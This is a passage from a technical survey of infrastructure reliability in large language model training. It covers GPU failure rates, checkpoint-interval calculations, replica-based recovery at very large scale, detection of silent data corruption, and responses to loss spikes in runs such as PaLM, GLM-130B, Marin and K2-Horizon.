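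| Acme | Over 1,000 | 1–2 days | At least 24,000–48,000 | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |

The last column varies by a factor of more than 25, whereas it would be constant if M were the same everywhere. Part of the spread arises because the BLOOM figure counts only GPU failures, while the OPT figure counts every restart. Hardware and maintenance also differ. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on 480 GPUs, which would put that cluster close to Meta's later job if there were just one problem a week. A figure from one cluster is therefore only a rough guide to another.

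It is better established that failures become more frequent with scale. Meta studied two research clusters, with about 24,000 A100s in total, for 11 months, and Lablup cites the study as further evidence of this pattern. The clusters ran varied research jobs, so the pattern is not limited to one very large run.

The causes change over time. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, hardware again accounted for 78% of the interruptions. Faulty GPU computation had fallen to 7.4% after engineers fixed specific faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively, and memory was now the largest cause, at 22.9%. On Lablup's cluster, the largest identified cause was the links between GPUs inside a node.

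The model's weakest assumption is that all GPUs are alike. Lablup used the NVIDIA driver's error codes to trace ten GPU failures to particular nodes. One node had three and another had two, so two nodes out of 63 produced half of the failures. An eight-hour test on the worst node would have had an almost 2% chance of encountering a failure. Three other nodes accounted for more than half of the times a node was left out of a 60-node job, largely because operators had set them aside as slow. At Meta, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors. In a job with about 4,000 servers and 678 interruptions, seven average servers would have caused about one. A team that finds and removes a few such machines will see far fewer failures than M/N predicts.

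The chance of failure also changes as hardware ages. One GPU on Lablup's cluster kept replacing defective rows of memory with spare ones, slowly at first and then more than 200 times within a week. It raised no error, but the server eventually stopped recognising it and the operators replaced it. Benoit, Perotin and colleagues point out that some calculations mistakenly treat a whole cluster as new after every failure, which would be correct only if each repair also made thousands of other processors new.

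Finally, failures can have a common cause. A firmware bug put storage drives on Meta's servers into read-only mode, and any drive with the same firmware was at risk. Failures from software bugs also needn't grow in proportion to the number of GPUs. Some bugs stop a job of any size, and others appear only above a certain size.

These weaknesses matter most when engineers extrapolate. A job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 30 minutes at Llama 3's rate and every 50 minutes at the rate of Meta's later job. *MCCL* estimates that, at this scale, network links alone would cause failures less than half an hour apart, assuming that each link lasts five years on average. Salpekar and colleagues plan for a failure every 18 minutes. If that is right, failures per GPU are nearly three times as common as in their own 32,000-GPU job, and the simple model predicts too few.

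### How often to save a checkpoint

The mean time to failure determines how often a run should save its state. Suppose that a save holds up training for a time δ and that the run saves at intervals of T. Saving then costs a fraction δ/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs another T/(2M), where M now stands for the mean time to failure of the whole job. The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule:

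T = √(2δM).

Young published the formula in 1974, and Daly later refined it. Lablup applied it to measured values. The cluster had 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, so M was 56.2 hours, or 3,372 minutes. A save took about 18 seconds, or 0.3 minutes, so the best interval was

√(2 × 0.3 × 3,372) ≈ 45 minutes.

The team had been saving every 133.5 minutes. At that interval, saving took 0.2% of the time and lost work accounted for 2.0%. At 45 minutes, each would have taken 0.7%, reducing the total from 2.2% to 1.3% and gaining about nine hours in every thousand. The average failure destroyed 0.98 hours of work, close to the model's prediction of half the interval, or 1.1 hours. In the last phase of training, the team shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes. With slower saves of 30 seconds, the total was 1.8%, close to the minimum of 1.7%.

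Loading the checkpoint and data after a failure took another 33 minutes on average. The rule excludes this time because it doesn't depend on the interval, but on this cluster it took up a further 1% of the time. A faster network alone would probably not have helped much, as loading used only 21.5% of the storage system's maximum read speed.

Under the rule, the combined cost of saving and lost work is √(2δ/M). If saves take equally long, a job with four times as many GPUs should save twice as often and will still lose twice the share of its time. With 18-second saves throughout, the three jobs compare as follows:

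| Job | Mean time to failure | Best interval | Time lost to saves and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-node training | 56.2 hours | 45 minutes | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 | 3.1 hours | 11 minutes | 5.7% |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 18% |

*A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, describes the rule as an approximation. The rule assumes a constant failure rate and no failures during a save, and it becomes less accurate when the checkpoint interval isn't short compared with the time between failures, as in the last row. Benoit and colleagues propose a different strategy for machines whose failure rate changes with age.

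The better remedy at large scale is to make saves faster. If the save time δ falls to a hundredth, the time lost falls to a tenth. Fast saves let ByteDance's system checkpoint after every step. Epoch AI argues that keeping checkpoints in GPU memory would allow training on more than a million GPUs despite hardware failures. But faster saves don't shorten restarts, which became the larger problem at Meta.

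### Recovering at 100,000 GPUs

At 32,000 GPUs, Meta's ordinary method of restarting everything worked well, and the job trained for 95–97% of the time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart could take 10 minutes, partly because network connections opened slowly, and the first step after a restart took several minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The job also loses any work done since the last checkpoint. Meta writes the full state to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Under the simple model, a job that fails every 18 minutes on average would run for 33 minutes without a failure only about one time in six.

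Meta's solution is to let a failure stop only one part of the job. The 98,000 H100s in its test formed 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. Recovery then goes as follows:

1. A GPU fails, and its replica doesn't deliver its gradients. After 60 seconds the other replicas drop it from the all-reduce.
2. They repeat the step if they have to and carry on with 11 replicas.
3. The failed replica gets a replacement node, restarts, and copies the current weights and optimizer state from the healthy replicas while they train.
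4. In its first step back it contributes a gradient of zero. All 12 replicas receive the same sum, apply the same update and are identical again.

NCCL can't drop and add members this way, so Meta wrote its own all-reduce, in which the server's CPU manages the connections and the GPU handles the data.

Meta could afford only one short test at full size. Its engineers killed a replica, and the others took about three minutes to recover. Half of that delay came from a feature that smooths changes in power use and from a bug, both of which the team says it can now avoid. When the replica rejoined, it held up the others for another 100 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues put the total at three minutes per failure, which appears to assume that both fixes work. In every 18 minutes, the job would then train for 8 minutes with 12 replicas and 7 minutes with 11:

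(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%.

With the measured delays, the result is about 72%. The team also tested whether losing and regaining replicas harms the trained model. It found no significant effect, but it had to run the test on 256 GPUs and acknowledges that the finding may not hold at full scale.

Recovery was much less smooth on Lablup's cluster, where the software retried about 10 minutes after a failure. Of 12 series of retries, four restarted training, three of them on the first retry. In one of the other series, the software retried 30 times while the cause remained. Another time, retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, so the job couldn't get its 60 nodes. Manual recovery had a median downtime of 3.3 hours and once took 53 hours, while the four successful automatic recoveries had a median of 1.9 hours. Some failures happened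 at night or at weekends, when nobody could respond quickly. An agent that read the error and decided whether to retry could save much of this time. Testing such an agent wouldn't require a large cluster, because an expired licence produces the same error on two nodes as on 60.

Warning signs before a failure would also help, but they are hard to find. Lablup searched 751 metrics around its ten traceable GPU failures, and no metric stood out in every type of failure. The strongest signals differed even between two similar failures on the same node.

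### What a small test misses

Some failures are missing from small tests only because they are rare. A GPU dropping out looks much the same in a one-node job as in a large one, so an evaluator could observe the failure in a small job by waiting for it, running hundreds of tests, or causing it on purpose.

Other problems occur only above a certain size, so repeating a small test will never produce them. The clearest example is Lablup's cluster, which had shown no major problem in tests on two to four nodes. With 60 nodes, training took more than eight hours to start instead of minutes, wasting nearly 4,000 GPU-hours per start. Each node's storage traffic looked normal, and the training log showed only a delay, so an agent with access to only that log could not have found the cause. Lablup ran the cluster jointly with SK Telecom, the model developer Upstage, NVIDIA and the storage company VAST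 Data, and they found the cause only after putting the measurements from all the layers on one timeline. The program was meant to read large files from beginning to end, but the requests that reached the storage system were small and scattered. Sixty nodes making such requests at once overwhelmed the service that keeps track of the files. After the engineers gave each rank its own files and changed some storage settings, start-up took less than eight minutes.

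Training on the same cluster was also 22% slower on 60 nodes than on 16 until engineers changed the sharding. At Meta, all the GPUs in a large job can pause at once, for instance to wait for a checkpoint, which changes the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. Eight H100s, rated at 700 watts each, can change it by at most 5.6 kilowatts.

Engineers can test some effects of scale without GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues simulated a job of 100,000 ranks on CPUs and found that the replicas took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. They cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPU cluster was ready, and the real machines later took the same 0.7 seconds. A CPU simulation can't reveal faults in the GPU code, however.

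Other problems appear only after a run has gone on for a while. Memory wear on Lablup's cluster built up over 55 days, and SmolLM3 slowed down because of a growing index. Llama 3's speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat, a pattern that shows only after several days. An hour-long test would not expose any of these problems, even with more GPUs. Most of the agent tests described earlier end within 24 hours.

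Some faults appear only when a job runs on several machines for hours. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defective GPU at ByteDance that made every rank in a job hang almost simultaneously. No machine reported an error, and the job timed out 10 minutes later. The machines all passed the engineers' standard hardware tests. The fault came back only when the engineers trained GPT-2 on several machines for more than six hours.

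## Silent data corruption in training hardware

The defective GPU at ByteDance stopped the job, but a GPU can also return a wrong number and keep working, with no error message or unusual reading. Engineers call this silent data corruption. In training, thousands of GPUs combine their results at every step, so one wrong number can affect every copy of the model.

### How one wrong number spreads

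GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. These codes don't cover the circuits that multiply and add. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that some communication paths also lack this protection.

The damage depends on which bit is wrong. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and seven fraction bits that form a whole number f. Its value is

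(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128).

For 1.0, s is 0, e is 127 and f is 0. Flipping a single bit changes it as follows:

| Flipped bit | New bits (sign, exponent, fraction) | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1.0 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111111 0000001 | 1.008 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01111111 1000000 | 1.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111111 0000000 | Infinity |

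In this format, an exponent of all ones means infinity if the fraction is zero and NaN ("not a number") otherwise. The bit flip that turns 1.0 into infinity therefore turns 1.5 into NaN. The same flip turns 0.02, a typical size for a weight, into about 7 × 10³⁶.

Collective operations then spread the error to other GPUs. In the earlier example, four copies of a model had gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for one weight, which averaged 0.3. If one exponent bit flips in the second gradient, 0.4 becomes 1.6, and the all-reduce gives all four copies an average of 0.6. They make the same wrong update and stay identical, so comparing their weights doesn't reveal the error. The comparison helps only if the error happens after the all-reduce, for example in one GPU's optimizer update. A NaN does more damage, because any sum that includes it is also NaN. Gradient clipping uses the norm of all the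 gradients to scale each one, so a single NaN can turn every weight into NaN within one step.

### How often it happens

Silent data corruption is rare on any one GPU but routine in large runs. It caused six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every nine days. In its first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), Google expected it to affect training every week or two. For the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google repeated about 0.25% of training steps because their metrics looked suspicious, and 6% of these repeats, or about one training step in 6,700, confirmed faulty hardware. Meta (2025) estimates about one fault per thousand devices, which would mean about 16 defective GPUs in a cluster the size of Llama 3's.

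Such figures may leave out many unnoticed cases. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would have an incident about every five days, while only about one in 30,000 eight-hour tests on eight GPUs would have one. The rate fell as engineers removed bad GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second.

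### Faulty and healthy nodes side by side

In the main study of the effects, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, using the same data and a compiler that fixes the order of instructions. Healthy nodes produced results identical to the last bit, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

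To study single operations, they compared the output of every attention and feed-forward block, the two main parts of each layer, and then overwrote the faulty node's values with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 nodes produced errors in this setting. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values from attention in the forward pass were wrong, while on seven others the share was below one in 100 million. The errors often came in bursts, and some were very large. In one backward computation, the average error reached about 10¹³ times the correct value.

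To study single training steps, the team let errors build up through the forward and backward passes, then reset the weights after each one. Even in the worst step on the worst node, the norm of the gradient error was only 5.1% of the true gradient's norm.

Finally, they trained a model of about 8 billion parameters for 2,500 steps without any corrections. The loss curves on all 15 nodes looked the same as on healthy ones, but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy nodes. One node matched its partner exactly until step 450, then began to drift quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. Apparently, a small error is enough to change the course of training, and further errors add little to the drift.

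Training that takes a different path on a faulty node does not necessarily produce a worse model. When the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an already trained model, on sets of multiple-choice questions, most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the team had shuffled the data differently. But on one question set, the loss jumped on three nodes. On one of these, it jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every test question wrong, while the healthy node's model got 91% right. The same faulty node had produced normal models on other question sets.

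Meta argues that training's natural resilience to such errors is inadequate in most realistic cases, but gives no measurements of trained models. The results of Ma and colleagues support a narrower concern, that small errors usually do little harm but occasional large ones can ruin a model. A large job would reduce the small errors further, since averaging across 128 data-parallel copies would shrink a 5.1% error in one copy's gradient to roughly 0.04%. But an infinity or a NaN in one copy's gradient would still carry through to the average. The study may also understate the danger, because 2,500 steps is a short run and the monitoring made some faults rarer by keeping the chips less busy.

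### Means of detection

**Hardware tests** run calculations with known answers. Meta's Fleetscanner does this during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover all the company's machines. Another tool, Ripple, runs very short tests alongside ordinary work and covers the machines in days. Meta (2022) reported that these short tests found 70% of data corruptions within 15 days, but only the maintenance tests could find the other 30%.

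Hardware tests do worse on GPUs used for training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SDCs in the Wild* that synthetic stress tests missed over 60% of defective GPUs at ByteDance. They examined 23 such GPUs and found that some failed only in particular operations, or only when the inputs were in a certain range. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Testing before deployment can't catch every fault, because about 40% appeared around a year after the GPUs entered service. Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times on one defective GPU, and only one run went wrong.

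**Deterministic replay** repeats a suspicious step and compares the results. At Google it identifies a faulty chip within minutes, whereas earlier runs could lose many hours. It works only if healthy hardware gives exactly the same result twice. Engineers therefore have to fix the order of additions inside kernels and collective operations, because rounding makes a sum depend on that order. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258.

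ByteDance always trains this way. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01% and a 70% cut in debugging time. Their diagnosis program, SDCHunter, splits a suspect job in half, gives both halves the same data and compares hashes (short fingerprints of the numbers) wherever one pipeline stage passes results to the next. This takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour without the suspect machines. A slower comparison then finds the individual GPU. SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs. In a test on real cases it caught every defective GPU, but the test included only confirmed cases, so it doesn't measure how many SDCHunter misses.

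Engineers start a replay only when something looks wrong, so they can miss corruption that has no visible symptom, as was the case in most of ByteDance's incidents. Replay also detects a fault only if it happens again. On some of the GPUs that SDCHunter found, the fault recurred in every replay, but on others it recurred in as few as one in 100 million.

**Duplicate computation** can detect corruption before any symptom appears. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a shadow copy of the model that repeats the work of a different data-parallel copy at each step. With 128 copies, this needs 0.8% more GPUs but checks each copy only once every 128 steps. If a GPU corrupts one step in 1,000, the shadow would catch it after about 128,000 steps on average, which is almost the length of OPT-175B's training schedule. Checking every copy at every step would require twice as many GPUs.

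AEGIS avoids much of this overhead by checking computations that training already repeats. When a run recomputes activations in the backward pass, AEGIS compares fingerprints of the first and second results. This comparison found 12 of AEGIS's 18 incidents. It can't detect an error that a GPU makes the same way both times, or an error in an operation that the run doesn't repeat.

**Checksums** test a matrix product without computing it again. Suppose that A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of AB are (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The same totals follow from A and the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15:

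1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50 for an entry in the second row of the matrix product AB, that row adds up to 97 instead of the expected 93, and the check fails. For square matrices 4,096 wide, the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic of the multiplication.

Rounding makes the checksum totals differ slightly even on healthy chips. The standard formula for the permitted difference requires the matrix width times the relative rounding step to be at most 0.01. For bfloat16 and a width of 4,096, that product is 4,096/128 = 32, far above the limit. Ma and colleagues therefore ran their checksums in a 4-byte format. The checksums regularly flagged errors on only one of the 15 faulty nodes. Many errors may have been too small to detect or have occurred outside matrix multiplication.

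Work from 2026 has improved on this. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) measured the rounding differences on a healthy GPU and set a threshold for bfloat16 with an estimated one false alarm per million multiplications. This threshold caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits but none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. AEGIS computes its checksums from the 4-byte running totals that the GPU keeps during a multiplication, before rounding. When it used the rounded results instead, an injected error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be caught as reliably. When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation while the GPU is waiting for another pipeline stage. The whole system slowed training by 0.86% in production, where it checked only a sample of the multiplications, and by up to 2.6% in tests with full checking.

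Lei and colleagues compared AEGIS with the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight faulty machines. AEGIS caught all eight over repeated training runs, and the diagnostics caught two. The comparison favours AEGIS because these machines had already passed offline tests before they entered the cluster. No single method within AEGIS caught all eight. Other checks later found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, in a part of the model it didn't cover.

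### Telling a bad chip from a software bug

An agent that sees a loss spike or a strange crash has to decide whether the cause is a bad chip, a software bug or unstable optimization. Error messages can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a GPU corrupted the assignment of tokens to experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The program stopped later at a correct line of code, with an error about mismatched array sizes. An agent that only read the code would look for a bug that didn't exist, as ByteDance's engineers sometimes did for weeks.

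A better approach is to go back to a checkpoint and run the same steps several times, with the order of additions and all the random choices fixed:

| Result of the reruns | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Identical every time, including the spike, even on other machines | Unstable optimization, bad data or an ordinary bug |
| Different, with the first difference always on the same GPU | A defective GPU |
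| Different, with the first difference on various GPUs | A timing bug, such as reading data before another operation has finished writing it |

The agent would still need other experiments to separate the causes in the first row. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the hardware is at fault. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug in the training software made a kernel write outside its own memory. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks that catch defective GPUs and have also exposed timing and communication bugs. One bad machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs with smaller activations.

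A few clean reruns do not rule out a hardware fault. ByteDance engineers started ten runs from one checkpoint on a cluster with a defective GPU. Six had loss spikes, at varying steps, and four did not. At that rate, two runs in a row would be clean 16% of the time.

Two common debugging habits can also mislead an agent: reproducing the problem on fewer machines and adding more logging. In ByteDance's experiments, changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did. When engineers logged intermediate results in detail, two bad GPUs made fewer errors.

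The agent therefore needs a training program that was deterministic from the start, the exact data and checkpoint, and permission to use spare machines. SDCHunter and AEGIS already automate much of the search with fixed procedures. Neither of those teams nor Ma and colleagues tested a language-model agent on the problem. An agent could probably contribute more by writing deterministic versions of new kernels or investigating mismatches that turn out to be software bugs.

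### Injected bit flips on one GPU

Researchers without defective chips can simulate their errors by flipping bits on purpose, which requires only one GPU. Altenbernd and colleagues did this inside matrix multiplications while training small models. In a model with 60 million parameters, they injected faults in one of every ten steps. Flips in the three highest exponent bits produced NaNs, flips in the next two raised the loss, and flips in the other bits had no measurable effect on the loss. Faults in the backward pass could raise the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, while faults in the forward pass mostly did little lasting harm. Repeating the latest step after an alarm was an effective remedy.

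In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) also injected faults into small models, but they found that some faults in the forward pass had lasting effects. These faults were in the queries and keys, the vectors that attention uses to compare tokens. The disagreement suggests that results depend on how researchers inject the faults. Protecting the vulnerable parts slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

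Real faults are also more complicated than a single random bit flip. On one of ByteDance's GPUs, a defective matrix unit produced wrong values mostly in groups of four, at regular intervals across the output. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) criticises software fault injection for relying on hypothetical error patterns. It instead simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, which took three million hours of simulator time.

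A test on a single GPU also leaves out the all-reduce that spreads an error to healthy machines. An agent would not have to find the bad GPU among thousands, which is the part of the problem SDCHunter was built for.

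## When to roll back, skip data or change settings after a loss spike

If a loss spike returns when engineers replay the same steps on other machines, faulty hardware is probably not the cause. They can then wait for the loss to recover, go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some of the data, lower the learning rate or change the model. They usually have to choose before they know what caused the spike.

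### What a spike looks like

The loss always fluctuates, so engineers need a rule for what counts as a spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models on six open language models, compares the loss y at each step with the median m of recent steps:

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD is the median distance of recent losses from that running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

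Loss spikes vary widely in size and duration. In the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, the loss once jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step (z ≈ 15) and training continued unaffected. Another time, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, calls short spikes narrow and long ones wide. Narrow spikes barely affect the model, but wide ones can lower its benchmark scores almost to the level of guessing.

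### Known causes

Training can collapse when attention scores grow too large. Each score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 1 and 2 give weights of 27% and 73%. Scores of 10 and 20 give 0.005% and 99.995%, so the token attends almost entirely to one other token. QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them.

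Adam's running averages can also lag behind the gradients. Adam divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients that keeps a fraction β₂ of its old value at each step. If a weight's gradients suddenly become ten times larger and stay that way, the update ten steps later is 4.9 times its normal size with β₂ = 0.999, because v is still too small for the new gradients. With β₂ = 0.95, it is only 1.1 times its normal size. Both figures assume the usual setting for m, the running average of the gradients (β₁ = 0.9). *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) reports a pattern that fits this in one image model, where 14 of 15 loss spikes came one to eight steps after gradients in the first layer had outgrown their running average. A layer in the middle of the network showed no such warning sign before any of the spikes.

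Low precision causes a slower kind of failure. The model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Adding the same amount to all the logits shouldn't matter, since softmax depends only on their differences. But in bfloat16, the representable numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Logits of 0.2 and 0.9 make one token twice as likely as the other, while 256.2 and 256.9 both round to 256 and make them equally likely. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues trained small models whose logits drifted in this way. The runs looked healthy for a long time, then diverged and never recovered. They diverged sooner with lower precision in the last layer, and with 4-byte precision they didn't diverge for as long as they were trained. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most spikes in a large mixture-of-experts model to low precision and to outliers,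 meaning activations far larger than the rest.

A batch of unusual text can produce a large gradient, and a learning rate can be too high for the model's current weights. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature λ, a plain gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 2.2, the factor is −1.2, so each step overshoots and lands further away. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights, in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps before the weights settle in a flatter region. Researchers don't yet know whether spikes in large runs work this way.

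### PaLM and GLM-130B

When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022, the loss spiked roughly 20 times, according to *COPUS* (2026). After a spike, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before it, skipped the data that had triggered it, and carried on. Recovering this way doesn't show that the data was bad in itself. In their 2022 paper on PaLM, Chowdhery and colleagues report that training on the same batches from other checkpoints caused no spike. The batches were harmful only in combination with a particular state of the weights and the optimizer, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the optimizer state.

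The K2-Horizon models support this conclusion. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the smaller one had 509 spikes and the larger one 105, counting those on branches that the team later discarded. The smaller model's learning rate was twice as high, which may explain part of the difference.

Skipping data may also only postpone the problem. When Chen and colleagues restored an earlier optimizer state in a small model and skipped the batches that had triggered spikes, new spikes came later. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well.

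Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, changed a training setting to deal with loss spikes. They trained a model with 130 billion parameters on 768 A100s, after more than 30 failed trials at about that size. A jump in the gradient norm usually came a few steps before a collapse, and the abnormal gradients mostly came from the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. When the team multiplied that layer's gradients by 0.1, most spikes disappeared. The final run still diverged three times at a late stage, and shrinking the gradients further helped again.

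It is less clear why this worked. Adam divides by √v, so multiplying the embedding layer's gradients by a constant 0.1 has little effect on that layer's updates. The benefit may have come through gradient clipping, because one layer with abnormally large gradients can raise the norm of the whole gradient and so shrink the updates to all the others. *Spike No More* (2023) tested what appears to be the same remedy on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the models still had spikes. Zeng and colleagues had also taken other precautions, changing the normalization and dealing with attention scores too large for FP16.

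### Marin's attempts to save a run

Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its experiments while they are running, kept a detailed record of one remedy after another. Its 32-billion-parameter run in 2025 had many more spikes than its earlier 8-billion-parameter run. The loss recovered quickly at first, so the team let the run continue and added more measurements. Then it began to intervene:

| Change | Result |
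|---|---|
| Gradient clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.2 at step 56,400 | Spikes continued |
| Limit on unusually large optimizer updates from step 72,200 | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Steps with unusually large updates skipped | Spikes continued |
| Optimizer state rebuilt, restart from step 80,000 | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| Muon, a different optimizer, from step 80,000 | Spikes came slightly later, then the loss kept rising |
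| QK-Norm added to the weights from step 80,000 | Loss rose once, recovered within 10 billion tokens (about 300 steps), and had no more spikes |

The last three attempts all started from the same checkpoint, so they give better evidence about the cause than a single rescue would. Rebuilding the optimizer state helped only temporarily, which suggests that the problem was in the weights. After Marin added QK-Norm, which acts directly on attention scores, the run went another 80,000 steps without a spike. But that branch also raised the learning rate gradually over its first 1,000 steps, and Marin lists no branch that tried this alone. Marin also says that it had not tuned Muon properly. Its trial of a 70-billion-parameter model had been stable without QK-Norm, so not every large model needs it.

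Later in the same run, near step 190,000, the training loss suddenly rose to a new level and stayed there, but this rise had a different cause. The loss on separate validation text didn't change, and it should have risen too if the model had been unstable. The team traced the rise to its shuffling method, which picked documents at fixed intervals and could put similar ones together. It restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and the jump did not return. An agent that saw only the training loss could have lowered the learning rate unnecessarily.

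### Prevention at Kimi and DeepSeek

Moonshot, a Chinese company, reported training its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes, as cited in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It used the Muon optimizer with a rule called QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights when attention scores pass a limit. If the limit is 100 and the largest score is 400, halving both sets of weights brings the score down to 100. DeepSeek reported that it never needed to roll back the training of DeepSeek-V3, which used 14.8 trillion tokens. Neither company trained a second full-size model without its precautions, so the reports don't establish which precautions mattered.

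DeepSeek's next generation was less stable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, in which spikes kept returning after simple rollbacks. The spikes consistently came with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the router seemed to make the outliers worse. The team used two remedies:

- It limited the values inside each expert, so that one part stays between −10 and 10 and another cannot exceed 10.
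- When a spike occurs, software rolls the run back a short distance and, for a while, chooses experts with a slightly older copy of the weights. This breaks the immediate feedback between the router and the rest of the model. It costs about 20% more time while it is active, but little over the whole run.

DeepSeek writes that it does not fully understand why these remedies work. The blog post *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) points out that V4 already normalizes its queries and keys and so doesn't need QK-Clip. Controlling attention scores evidently did not prevent this other kind of instability.

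*InfiX-V1* describes adding a similar limit on expert values in the middle of a run, after spikes had appeared. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the limit. This comparison is better evidence than a recovery in a single run.

### The repeated rollbacks of K2-Horizon

The most detailed recent record comes from the largest K2-Horizon model. Its team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and resumed from the latest one after most serious spikes. The team went back further 40 times in 450,000 steps, by up to 4,217 steps. In the first of two phases, 184 of the 267 spikes happened on branches that the team later discarded.

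Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and training passed the same point without trouble. If the replay used the same batches, as it seems to have done, then slightly different weights made them harmless, which agrees with PaLM's test. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. Software resumed the run from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that stretch.

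A constant learning rate may have contributed to spikes later in the run. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model whose learning rate fell throughout training, and most of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The new 32-billion-parameter model, the most similar to it in design, held its rate constant and had only 52% of its spikes by that point. The new model's team suggests the constant rate as the reason but did not test it.

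The gradient norm gave little warning. Only an increase in the last ten steps before a spike helped predict it, and that increase may already have been part of the spike. This fits the few steps of warning that the gradient norm gave in GLM-130B's training, which is enough time for software to skip an update but not for a person or an agent to investigate.

Other metrics could give earlier warning. Huang and colleagues deliberately reduced the precision of attention's backward pass in an 8-billion-parameter model. In one run, the changes in the attention weights became concentrated in a few directions about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and gradient norm were still falling. At 10 seconds per step, that would be about 11 hours of warning, although the team already knew what the fault was and where to look.

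### Choosing a response

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The spike is narrow and the loss is returning to its old curve | More wasted steps if the loss doesn't recover |
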